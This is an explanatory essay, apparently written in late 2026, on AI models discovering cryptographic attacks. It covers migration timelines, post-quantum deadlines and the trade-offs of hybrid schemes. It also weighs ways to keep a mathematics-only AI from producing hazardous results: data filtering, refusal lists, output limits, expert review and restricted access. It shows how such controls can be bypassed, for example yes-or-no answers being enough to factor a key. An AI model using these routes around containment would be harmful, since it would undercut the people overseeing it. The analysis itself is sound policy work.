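Private review gives some researchers privileged access, even when the mathematics is harmless. When OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, it had already chosen Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to lead an examination of the work. The day before, a panel of mathematics advisers had recommended that companies avoid naming reviewers in advance because it gives researchers unequal access, according to Enter.co. The three reviewers wrote that nobody should treat their involvement as certification. They also asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which it agreed to publish.

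The panel's advice makes sense for a harmless theorem, since early readers get a head start on the next paper. With a dangerous attack, some unequal access is unavoidable, because the people who can fix the problem need to know first. But the company should not be the only one choosing them. It could favour reviewers it likes, and early knowledge of an attack on a cryptocurrency could be worth a lot of money.

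Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of the review group, urged AI laboratories on 20 November to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. He also asked the laboratories to publish attacks that failed. Without that information, he argued, people might abandon sound schemes.

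The review group's request that laboratories also report the effort behind each attempt matters because a failed search is stronger evidence against a flaw if the search was likely to find one. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. A failed search lowers that chance to about 4% if the search would find such a flaw 60% of the time, but only to about 9% if it would find one 10% of the time.

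Publishing failures would also make secrets harder to keep. A laboratory that released its failed attacks on nineteen schemes and said nothing about a twentieth would draw attention to the twentieth. A laboratory that had broken a scheme would therefore have a reason to publish no failures, unless it had agreed in advance to report on each scheme in a fixed list by a set date.

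## Can broken cryptography be replaced in time?

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple test of whether an organization has left it too late to replace its cryptography. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to migrate to a new scheme, and z the number of years until someone can break the old one. Some of the data will be at risk if

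x + y > z.

Mosca was thinking of quantum computers, but a mathematical discovery would shorten z in the same way.

### Working through the inequality

Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years, migrating to new encryption takes five, and the current encryption will be broken in three. The current encryption would have to last 15 years to protect messages sent just before the migration ends. An eavesdropper who records today's messages can read them in year 3, seven years too early, and can read messages sent between year 3 and year 5 as soon as they are sent.

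Even if the ministry finished migrating tonight, this morning's messages would become readable in year 3. But migrating in two years instead of five would keep three years of traffic from an eavesdropper, including all the messages sent after the break.

If someone already has a secret break, z is zero. The inequality then holds for any message that needs to stay secret, and a five-year migration gives the holder of the break five more years of readable traffic. The ministry cannot know this and may still be planning around a break in three or ten years. Since nobody else can measure z, the safest course is to shorten the migration time, y, and to avoid sending or keeping data whose secrecy would matter for decades.

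### Why signatures are easier to repair

Re-encrypting a message with a better scheme does not protect a copy that an eavesdropper has already recorded, so "harvest now, decrypt later" still works. But an owner can renew a signature by signing the same file with a new scheme and telling software to reject the old one. Signatures are therefore at risk only if y, the time needed to migrate, is greater than z, the time until the old scheme is broken. If y is five years and z is three, forgers would have two years to exploit the old scheme.

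Contracts and land records are an exception, because a court may need to check a signature decades later. Their owners have to add a new signature before the old scheme is broken, because afterwards nobody can tell an old signature from a recent forgery.

### Devices, hospitals and blockchains

Manufacturers often store the key that checks software updates in memory that nobody can rewrite. This prevents malware from replacing the key, but also prevents the manufacturer from replacing it if the signature scheme is broken. If attackers can forge update signatures, the device can't distinguish a genuine repair from an attack. Manufacturers can avoid this by installing a second key, for a different signature scheme, at the factory. Replacement also takes longer when each application and device comes with its own cryptography, because an organization has to update them all separately, according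 to the security company QuSecure, as reported by MeriTalk.

Hospitals usually cannot update a scanner or an infusion pump themselves. The manufacturer has to write the update and test that the machine still works safely, and hospital staff have to take the machine out of service to install it. Even ordinary updates can be installed late. When WannaCry disabled computers in British hospitals, Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Medical records should also stay private for a patient's lifetime, so hospitals have both a large x (the time data must stay secret) and a large y (the time it takes to replace the cryptography).

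A blockchain has no owner who can order an upgrade. Most of the people who run Bitcoin's software would have to agree on a new signature scheme, and then each holder would have to move their coins to a new address. Taproot, a less urgent change to Bitcoin's signatures, took nearly four years from proposal to activation in 2021. The new signatures would also be larger, so fewer payments would fit in each block. Some holders have lost their keys and can't move their coins, so the community would have to choose between freezing those coins and leaving them to thieves.

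### Official deadlines

NIST finalized the ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA standards in August 2024. Its draft phase-out plan from November 2024 would discourage 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and prohibit all RSA and elliptic-curve schemes in federal systems after 2035. According to Fakti.bg, NIST published a plan in October 2026 for replacing the vulnerable algorithms.

The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, sets the main US deadlines. It covers the government's most valuable and sensitive systems, apart from national security systems, which the NSA oversees. Agencies must use post-quantum schemes for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order also requires officials to propose a rule that would bind many federal contractors from the end of 2030.

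Two days later, the White House budget director set out the stages in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) and gave agencies 120 days to submit their plans. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has set similar target dates for British organizations, and ITPro lists them in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

| Date | US federal agencies | British organizations |
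|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Finish pilots and early migrations | Finish an inventory and an initial plan |
| End of 2030 | Protect key agreement on priority systems | Finish the most urgent migrations |
| End of 2031 | Replace signatures on priority systems | |
| 2035 | Finish the remaining systems | Finish everything |

Officials chose these dates with quantum computers in mind. Vought's memo says a machine able to break today's encryption may arrive "in the coming decade", but does not mention mathematical discoveries by AI.

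The deadlines are late even for the threat from quantum computers. A message sent under the old scheme just before the 2030 deadline, and meant to stay secret for ten years, needs protection until the end of 2040. But *Cloudflare Follows Google, Sets 2029 Deadline To Go Quantum-Proof* reports that research from Google and IBM suggests quantum computers could break the scheme as early as 2032. If so, an agency could meet its deadline and still leave that message exposed for eight years.

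### How far has migration got?

Web browsing is well ahead of most other uses in adopting post-quantum encryption. In April 2026, Cloudflare reported that more than 65% of the human traffic reaching its network used it. In December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, put the share of British internet traffic at around 70%, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show growth.

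These shares are high because so few companies control web browsing. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare explains that upgrading a web connection's encryption means changing only the browser and the server. Browsers update automatically, and a company like Cloudflare can change the server side for millions of websites at once.

Neither figure is much use for judging a bank's internal network or a factory's machines. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that just 27% of companies are on course to have the necessary protections in good time. Whitehouse also said that the internal networks of some large organizations need a lot of work. He compared the task with fixing the Y2K bug. Programmers then knew they had to update software before the year 2000, but the deadline for replacing cryptography is uncertain.

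A browser that uses ML-KEM to agree on a key usually still identifies the website with an older elliptic-curve or RSA signature. Replacing those signatures involves certificate issuers, browsers and servers, and the protection is incomplete until browsers stop accepting the old kind. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that Cloudflare and Google both aim to finish their post-quantum migrations, including this step, by 2029.

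### The statements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. Geller quotes the agencies as saying that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". ITPro quotes their assessment that "recent SI advances do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI.

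The NSA sounded more worried in its own statement the same day, saying that the discoveries, alongside concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators of classified networks to remove unapproved methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

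The two statements are compatible, although ITPro presents them as a disagreement. The joint statement denies only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it is consistent with an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one later. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the NSA was responding to the danger to data that adversaries are already recording.

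Neither US statement identified the discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December about a discovery, separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, that affects other algorithms in current use. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. Many people had assumed that the US statements referred to Anthropic's papers, and *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) says those papers fed into the government's advisory. This now looks wrong, or at least incomplete.

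Two governments have therefore vouched for a result that outsiders cannot check. Britain's confirmation is not fully independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal", according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*. Cloudflare sells security services, so he has some interest in alarming people. The discovery is probably real, but its practical effect is still unconfirmed.

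Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, responded to the US advisory by urging organizations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most urgent work by 1 January 2031, in keeping with Britain's existing timetable. He advised them to move "with urgency – but not panic", according to LBC.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint response on the evening of 2 December. They supported the US guidance and urged organizations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". They did not describe the discoveries either.

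### What the defenses cost

A hybrid scheme combines an older method with a post-quantum one. For example, a browser and a website might agree on the secret number 16 using Diffie–Hellman and the secret number 2041 using ML-KEM, then put both through a function that mixes them into a single key. An attacker who learns only one of the numbers can't calculate the key. Hybrid signatures are similar, but the software must require both signatures, since accepting either one alone would let a forger attack the weaker scheme.

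After researchers broke SIKE, the elliptic-curve half of such a hybrid still protected the traffic sent during SIKE's web trials. But once someone has a large quantum computer, a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM will be only as secure as ML-KEM alone.

Hybrids add little data, as the table shows, but the complexity they add is a real drawback. In his memo, Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Programmers have to maintain two schemes and later migrate again to remove the old one.

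| Method | Purpose | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Agreeing on a key | 64 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Agreeing on a key | 2,272 |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | Agreeing on a key | 2,336 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Agreeing on a key | 3,136 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Agreeing on a key | About 31,000 |
| Elliptic-curve signature | Signing | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signing | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Signing | 7,856 |

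Higher security levels protect against moderate improvements in attacks. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, advises organizations to choose the highest level their applications can support. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, and ML-KEM-1024 as AES-256. If a new attack cut the exponents by 28%, as the attack on HAWK-512 did, breaking ML-KEM-512 would take about 2^92 operations instead of 2^128, and breaking ML-KEM-1024 about 2^184 instead of 2^256. Bitcoin's miners already perform more than 2^92 simpler calculations in a year, so 2^92 is uncomfortably low, but 2^184 is still safe. Choosing ML-KEM-1024 over the middle version, ML-KEM-768, adds 38% to the data sent and would not help against a polynomial-time attack.

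Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA don't rely on lattices, but they are large and slow to create. A software update needs only one or two signatures, so their size and slow signing hardly matter there. A web connection commonly involves about five, which would total nearly 40,000 bytes. Hash functions also can't replace ML-KEM, because they don't let strangers agree on a key.

Unstructured lattices do provide a replacement. FrodoKEM-976, which uses them, targets the same security level as ML-KEM-768 but sends about 14 times as much data and takes more computation. A diplomatic service could easily manage the extra load for its messages, but it would be a much greater burden for a company that handles billions of short connections a day.

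### Cryptographic agility

Cryptographic agility means designing systems so that one cryptographic scheme can be quickly swapped for another. In Mosca's terms, it reduces y, the time migration takes, for both the present migration and the next one. It doesn't reduce x, the time data must stay secret, or protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

Vought's memo describes some ways to make algorithms easier to replace. Programmers can put the choice of algorithm in a settings file instead of writing it into the program, so an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release. Two computers can also negotiate which scheme to use from those they both support. The systems that store keys must handle the new types of key too. An agency first has to find out where it uses cryptography, and the memo recommends automated tools for this because the networks are too large to search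 by hand.

Attackers can also exploit flexibility. In a downgrade attack, someone tampers with the opening messages so that two computers settle on the weakest scheme they both support. In 2015 researchers showed they could make many web servers use 512-bit Diffie–Hellman, a leftover from the export rules of the 1990s. Agility therefore has to include disabling old schemes, which cuts off any customer or device that hasn't upgraded.

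Replacing a broken scheme also requires a second scheme that people trust. An organization whose software can easily switch schemes gains little if its only alternative relies on the same lattices as the scheme that failed.

### What if the replacement breaks too?

New mathematics may also break post-quantum schemes, as it broke SIKE. Anthropic's papers reduced confidence in structured lattices, which two of NIST's three finished standards rely on. An organization might reasonably question spending years installing ML-KEM if an AI system could break it soon afterwards.

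The hybrid addresses most of this objection for encryption. Adding ML-KEM to X25519 means an attacker must break both, so the connection is at least as safe as before unless programmers make a mistake. Waiting leaves the connection protected only by X25519, which Shor's algorithm is proven to break on a large enough quantum computer. The undisclosed discovery is another reason not to wait, although nobody has said which algorithms it affects.

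The objection is stronger for signatures and for hardware. A manufacturer that builds only ML-DSA into a car's permanent memory could face a recall if someone breaks ML-DSA in 2032. Hash-based signatures or a hybrid would be a better choice there. Lyubashevsky also warns that premature changes could do more harm than good. For example, a hastily designed replacement for ML-KEM would have had much less scrutiny.

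If new attacks appeared faster than defenders could migrate to new schemes, defenders would need to have several independent schemes already installed and be able to drop a broken one without rebuilding the system.

### When does AI code-breaking help defenders?

AI code-breaking helps defenders most when it finds a flaw in a scheme before anyone relies on it. HAWK's designers could withdraw it, but if the same attack had appeared ten years after adoption, engineers would have had to replace HAWK in every device that used it. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a candidate has a reason to keep it secret and hope that the world adopts the scheme, but it loses that opportunity if an AI finds the attack and it is published.

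Testing also costs much less than migration. The HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, so testing all nine candidates in that round at the same price would have cost about $900,000. In 2024 the White House estimated that federal agencies would spend about $7.1 billion on post-quantum migration between 2025 and 2035. Many searches would find nothing, but testing would be worth doing before NIST picks its next standards, even at a hundred times the price.

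Attackers gain the advantage once a scheme is widely used, because they can use a new attack as soon as it works, while defenders need years to replace the cryptography it breaks. RSA and elliptic curves are already widely used, and ML-KEM increasingly is too. AI systems might shorten migration by finding and rewriting old cryptography in large programs, but they can't speed up medical safety tests or persuade Bitcoin's users to agree to a change.

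Defenders also need to search for flaws at least as well as attackers do. If a company tests candidate schemes with a weak public model while a government uses a much stronger private one, the schemes that pass may contain flaws that only the government can find. Designers would then adopt those schemes with more confidence than the tests justify.

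## Can a mathematics-only system be kept from producing hazardous results?

Since replacing broken cryptography takes years, developers might prefer to stop a mathematics-only system from producing attacks. They could restrict what the system learns, which problems it accepts, what it may output or who may use it. Each restriction would prevent some harm, but none reliably separates dangerous mathematics from the rest.

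### Leaving topics out of training

A developer could remove papers on code-breaking from the training data. This would probably make attacks harder to find, because the attacks of 2026 relied heavily on earlier work. The HAWK attack supplied a missing step in a published argument, and the AES attack improved on one from 2013. A system trained without this earlier work would also have had to work out the starting points.

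Filtering training data has worked fairly well in biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data they used to train language models. The models stayed largely ignorant of the subject, even after considerable further training on such text, and performed about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. But much of what makes a pathogen dangerous can be learned only by experiment, whereas a capable system could derive a mathematical method from material that looks harmless.

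Removing that material too would exclude a lot of useful mathematics. Lattice reduction, which broke the knapsack schemes, also helps engineers solve integer programming problems. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a field with uses in wireless communication, medical imaging and cryptography. The conjecture concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A developer who excluded every field with uses in cryptography would have lost this result.

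### Square roots and factoring

A system could instead learn all of mathematics but refuse listed problems, such as factoring large numbers or recovering keys. This would stop the most direct requests. Few people outside cryptography need the factors of a 2048-bit number, so the refusals would mainly hinder researchers who test ciphers. Safeguards have already prevented CryptanalysisBench from including two models.

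Hazardous results are hard to prevent because a method for solving one problem often solves another. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proved that finding square roots modulo a composite number is essentially as hard as factoring that number.

Suppose someone has a method for finding square roots modulo 77 and wants to factor 77. They pick 9 and square it to get 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. They then use the method to find a square root of 4. There are four possible answers, and the method receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on their choice of 9.

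If the answer is 2, then 9² and 2² leave the same remainder, and 77 must divide

9² − 2² = (9 − 2) × (9 + 2) = 7 × 11.

77 divides the product (9 − 2)(9 + 2) but divides neither 7 nor 11 alone, so 7 and 11 each share a factor greater than 1 with 77. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor, gcd(9 − 2, 77) = 7, and the other factor is 11.

| Square root of 4 | Difference from 9 | Greatest common divisor with 77 |
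|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 77 (no help) |
| 68 | 59 | 1 (no help) |
| 75 | 66 | 11 |

Two of the four answers reveal a factor. This holds for any product of two different odd primes, so finding a factor takes two attempts on average, however large the number is.

Conversely, someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can easily find square roots modulo 7 and modulo 11 and combine them into square roots modulo 77. For example, 2 is a square root of 4 modulo 7, and 9 is a square root of 4 modulo 11. The number 9 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7 and remainder 9 when divided by 11, so it is a square root of 4 modulo 77.

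Rabin used his result to design a public-key scheme that is provably as hard to break as factoring, which nobody has proved for RSA. A system that refused to work on such equivalences therefore could not produce some of the proofs that make cryptography trustworthy.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

A developer could extend the list to square roots and every other problem known to be equivalent to factoring, but it would still contain only the connections that mathematicians had already found. Nobody in 1997 would have listed Kani's theorem about gluing curves, which researchers later used to break SIKE. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles about switches, yet its refutation has reportedly led to new attacks on structured lattices.

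A very broad list of problems to refuse would exclude too much. A fast method for any NP-complete problem could also be used to factor numbers, and these problems include many versions of timetabling, route planning and circuit checking. Refusing all of them would remove much of the reason for building the system.

Before a developer releases a new algorithm, reviewers can say that they see no dangerous use for it, but they can't prove that there is none. To prove that it offers no fast route to factoring, for example, they would have to prove that factoring has no fast algorithm at all, which nobody has been able to do. If factoring did have one, people could factor quickly with or without the new result.

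Mark Chen's reported instruction to OpenAI's staff shows the same difficulty. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, he told them to avoid mathematical or algorithmic problems that "might break cryptography". CzechCrunch's *Může AI roztavit internet?* dates his message to 12 November. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that he named lattice cryptography as one of the areas, and that some cryptographic work continues on a "need to know" basis. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of this.

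Because of the word "might", researchers have to guess where a problem could lead. It is unclear whether such a rule would have covered the company's work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some leading cryptographers were already worried after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results in October.

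### Yes-or-no answers and proofs

Limiting a system to yes-or-no answers makes it much harder for the system to manipulate its readers, but five such answers were enough to factor the toy RSA key. Limiting the number of answers would give more protection. If an operator could ask only 20 questions, even the best questions about an AES-128 key would usually leave about 2^108 possible keys, far too many to search. But 20 answers would also settle at most 20 conjectures, and mathematicians would not learn why any of them was true.

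Even a single answer can be hazardous. If a trusted system confirmed that a practical factoring algorithm exists, rivals would know that a search for it was worth funding.

Releasing only formal proofs would keep out false results, but a proof that an algorithm works usually has to describe the algorithm. A stricter rule could allow only proofs that something exists, without a method for constructing it. OpenAI's October proof about matrix multiplication gave no construction, but a mathematician published a constructive proof four weeks later. Withholding the construction may therefore gain only a little time, and it gives up most of the practical value, since engineers need the construction to implement the result.

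### Expert review before release

Human reviewers can recognise a dangerous use that no list mentions, so review should catch more than an automatic filter. Review works best when the target is stated in the result, as in the attack on HAWK. It is much less reliable for a result like Kani's, where the scheme at risk may not exist yet.

Review is also slow. The two researchers who checked the AES attack spent nearly a month on it, and at that pace 300 results would take about 50 person-years. Reviewers who looked only for danger could pass most results quickly, but the difficult ones could still take weeks. CzechCrunch says Anthropic's main lattice paper is 283 pages long. The outside cryptographers had two weeks with the drafts, which was enough to estimate the computing resources the attack would need but not to certify the proof. Anthropic predicts that human researchers may become the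 bottleneck as models produce more.

If dangerous results are rare, reviewers would hold back more harmless results than dangerous ones. Suppose a system produces 10,000 results, 10 of them dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly hold back 5% of the rest. They would stop nine dangerous results, miss one, and hold back about 500 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would remain unless reviewers very rarely held back harmless results.

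Each additional reviewer also makes a leak more likely, because reviewers learn whatever they review. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who publicized the Cryptography Incident Review Group, expects that more such bodies and "new publishing venues" will be needed, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

### Who may pose the questions?

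In 2026, developers relied heavily on restricting access to their strongest models. Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model on 7 April. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that only a closed network of partners received access, because of concerns about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

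Anthropic gave some of these partners access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organizations that maintain important software. *The technology could eventually favour the defenders* says the company was extending the project to another 40 such organizations, hoping they could fix bugs before similar models became widely available.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Path to Astra* says that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI had already begun offering different levels of access. According to unconfirmed figures from the newsletter LobsterBlog, a specialized model for approved users completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in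 August, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

Limiting who can use a model keeps it away from most criminals and lets approved mathematicians use it on any topic, but everyone else loses access to the strongest tools. The limit also doesn't stop the model from producing attacks. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find the attacks on HAWK and AES while the public had no access to it.

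Other models also catch up. Schneier on Security lists GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, among the models that broke schemes in CryptanalysisBench. By July 2026 it had reproduced 32 of the 49 known attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model from the previous September, had reproduced nine. On this measure, restricting access to Sonnet 4.5 would have given defenders less than ten months, which might be enough to fix many software bugs, but replacing a public-key scheme takes far longer.

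### Do safety frameworks cover mathematics?

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger precautions. None appears to have a separate threshold for cryptanalysis or dangerous mathematical results. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has a threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks.

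OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find new software flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets, with little human direction. A mathematics-only AI might discover a fast factoring algorithm without being able to do any of that. It could therefore fall below the Critical level in a hacking test and still produce a result more damaging than most software exploits.

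The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment is voluntary (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It is unclear whether the revision will mention mathematics.

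Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* notes that Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

A company could set a fairly precise threshold for cryptanalysis, such as promising special precautions whenever one of its models reduces the estimated number of steps needed to break a deployed scheme to below 2^100. The July attacks would not have qualified, since nobody was using HAWK and the AES attack covered only seven rounds. Such a rule would miss results whose uses nobody had recognised, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had followed it.

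The company would have to apply the rule to individual results as well as to models. Frameworks usually rely on tests of whether a model can do a task fairly reliably. A model that failed at cryptanalysis 999 times out of 1,000 would score badly, yet its one success could break a cryptographic scheme.

### Concentration or open access?

Restricting access to a powerful mathematical system concentrates its advantage in the developer and the developer's government. Intelligence agencies are among the most likely to have access, and they may hold large archives of recorded traffic and have the most to gain from keeping an attack secret. Outsiders without a comparable system can't tell whether the people with access have secretly broken a cryptographic scheme. Foreign users depend on the goodwill of a company and a government they had no say in choosing.

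This power can do harm even if no one abuses it. Chris Peikert argues in Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* that the lack of information about what AI can do to widely used cryptography "does real damage", because people can't decide which schemes to trust. Vinod Vaikuntanathan wrote in a social media thread, quoted by The Block, that using AI to look for weaknesses "is a must", since finding them before adversaries do is better. If only a few companies can look, their choice of targets determines which weaknesses the public hears about.

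Open access would reduce this concentration, but it would also give everyone, including attackers, the AI system at the same time. Attackers could use a new method immediately, while a hospital with the same system would still have to wait for a new scanner. A developer also cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it.

The risk also grows with the number of groups that have access. Suppose each group has an independent 1% chance of breaking a widely used scheme within a year. With 10 groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With 1,000 groups, success is almost certain, and if 50 of them would misuse the result, the chance that at least one of those 50 finds it is about 40%. Honest groups might find it first and warn everyone, but most users of the scheme would need years to act on the warning.

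Restrictions may not last long. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the US agencies expect these capabilities to become widely used, including by criminals and the country's adversaries. Defenders of restriction can still argue that a delay is valuable if organizations use it to replace vulnerable cryptography.

Openness is easier to justify for schemes that nobody uses yet, because each attack found spares people a later migration. There is a stronger case for restricting work on RSA, elliptic curves and increasingly ML-KEM, provided that the people with access don't all answer to one company or government. Academic cryptographers in several countries could receive the strongest models, as Peikert proposes, on condition that they report what they find to an independent body. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members come from the United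 States, Europe and Asia, is a possible template (Mediasat, *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken*, 2026). But AI companies still decide what to show the group, and they don't have to give its members access to their models.
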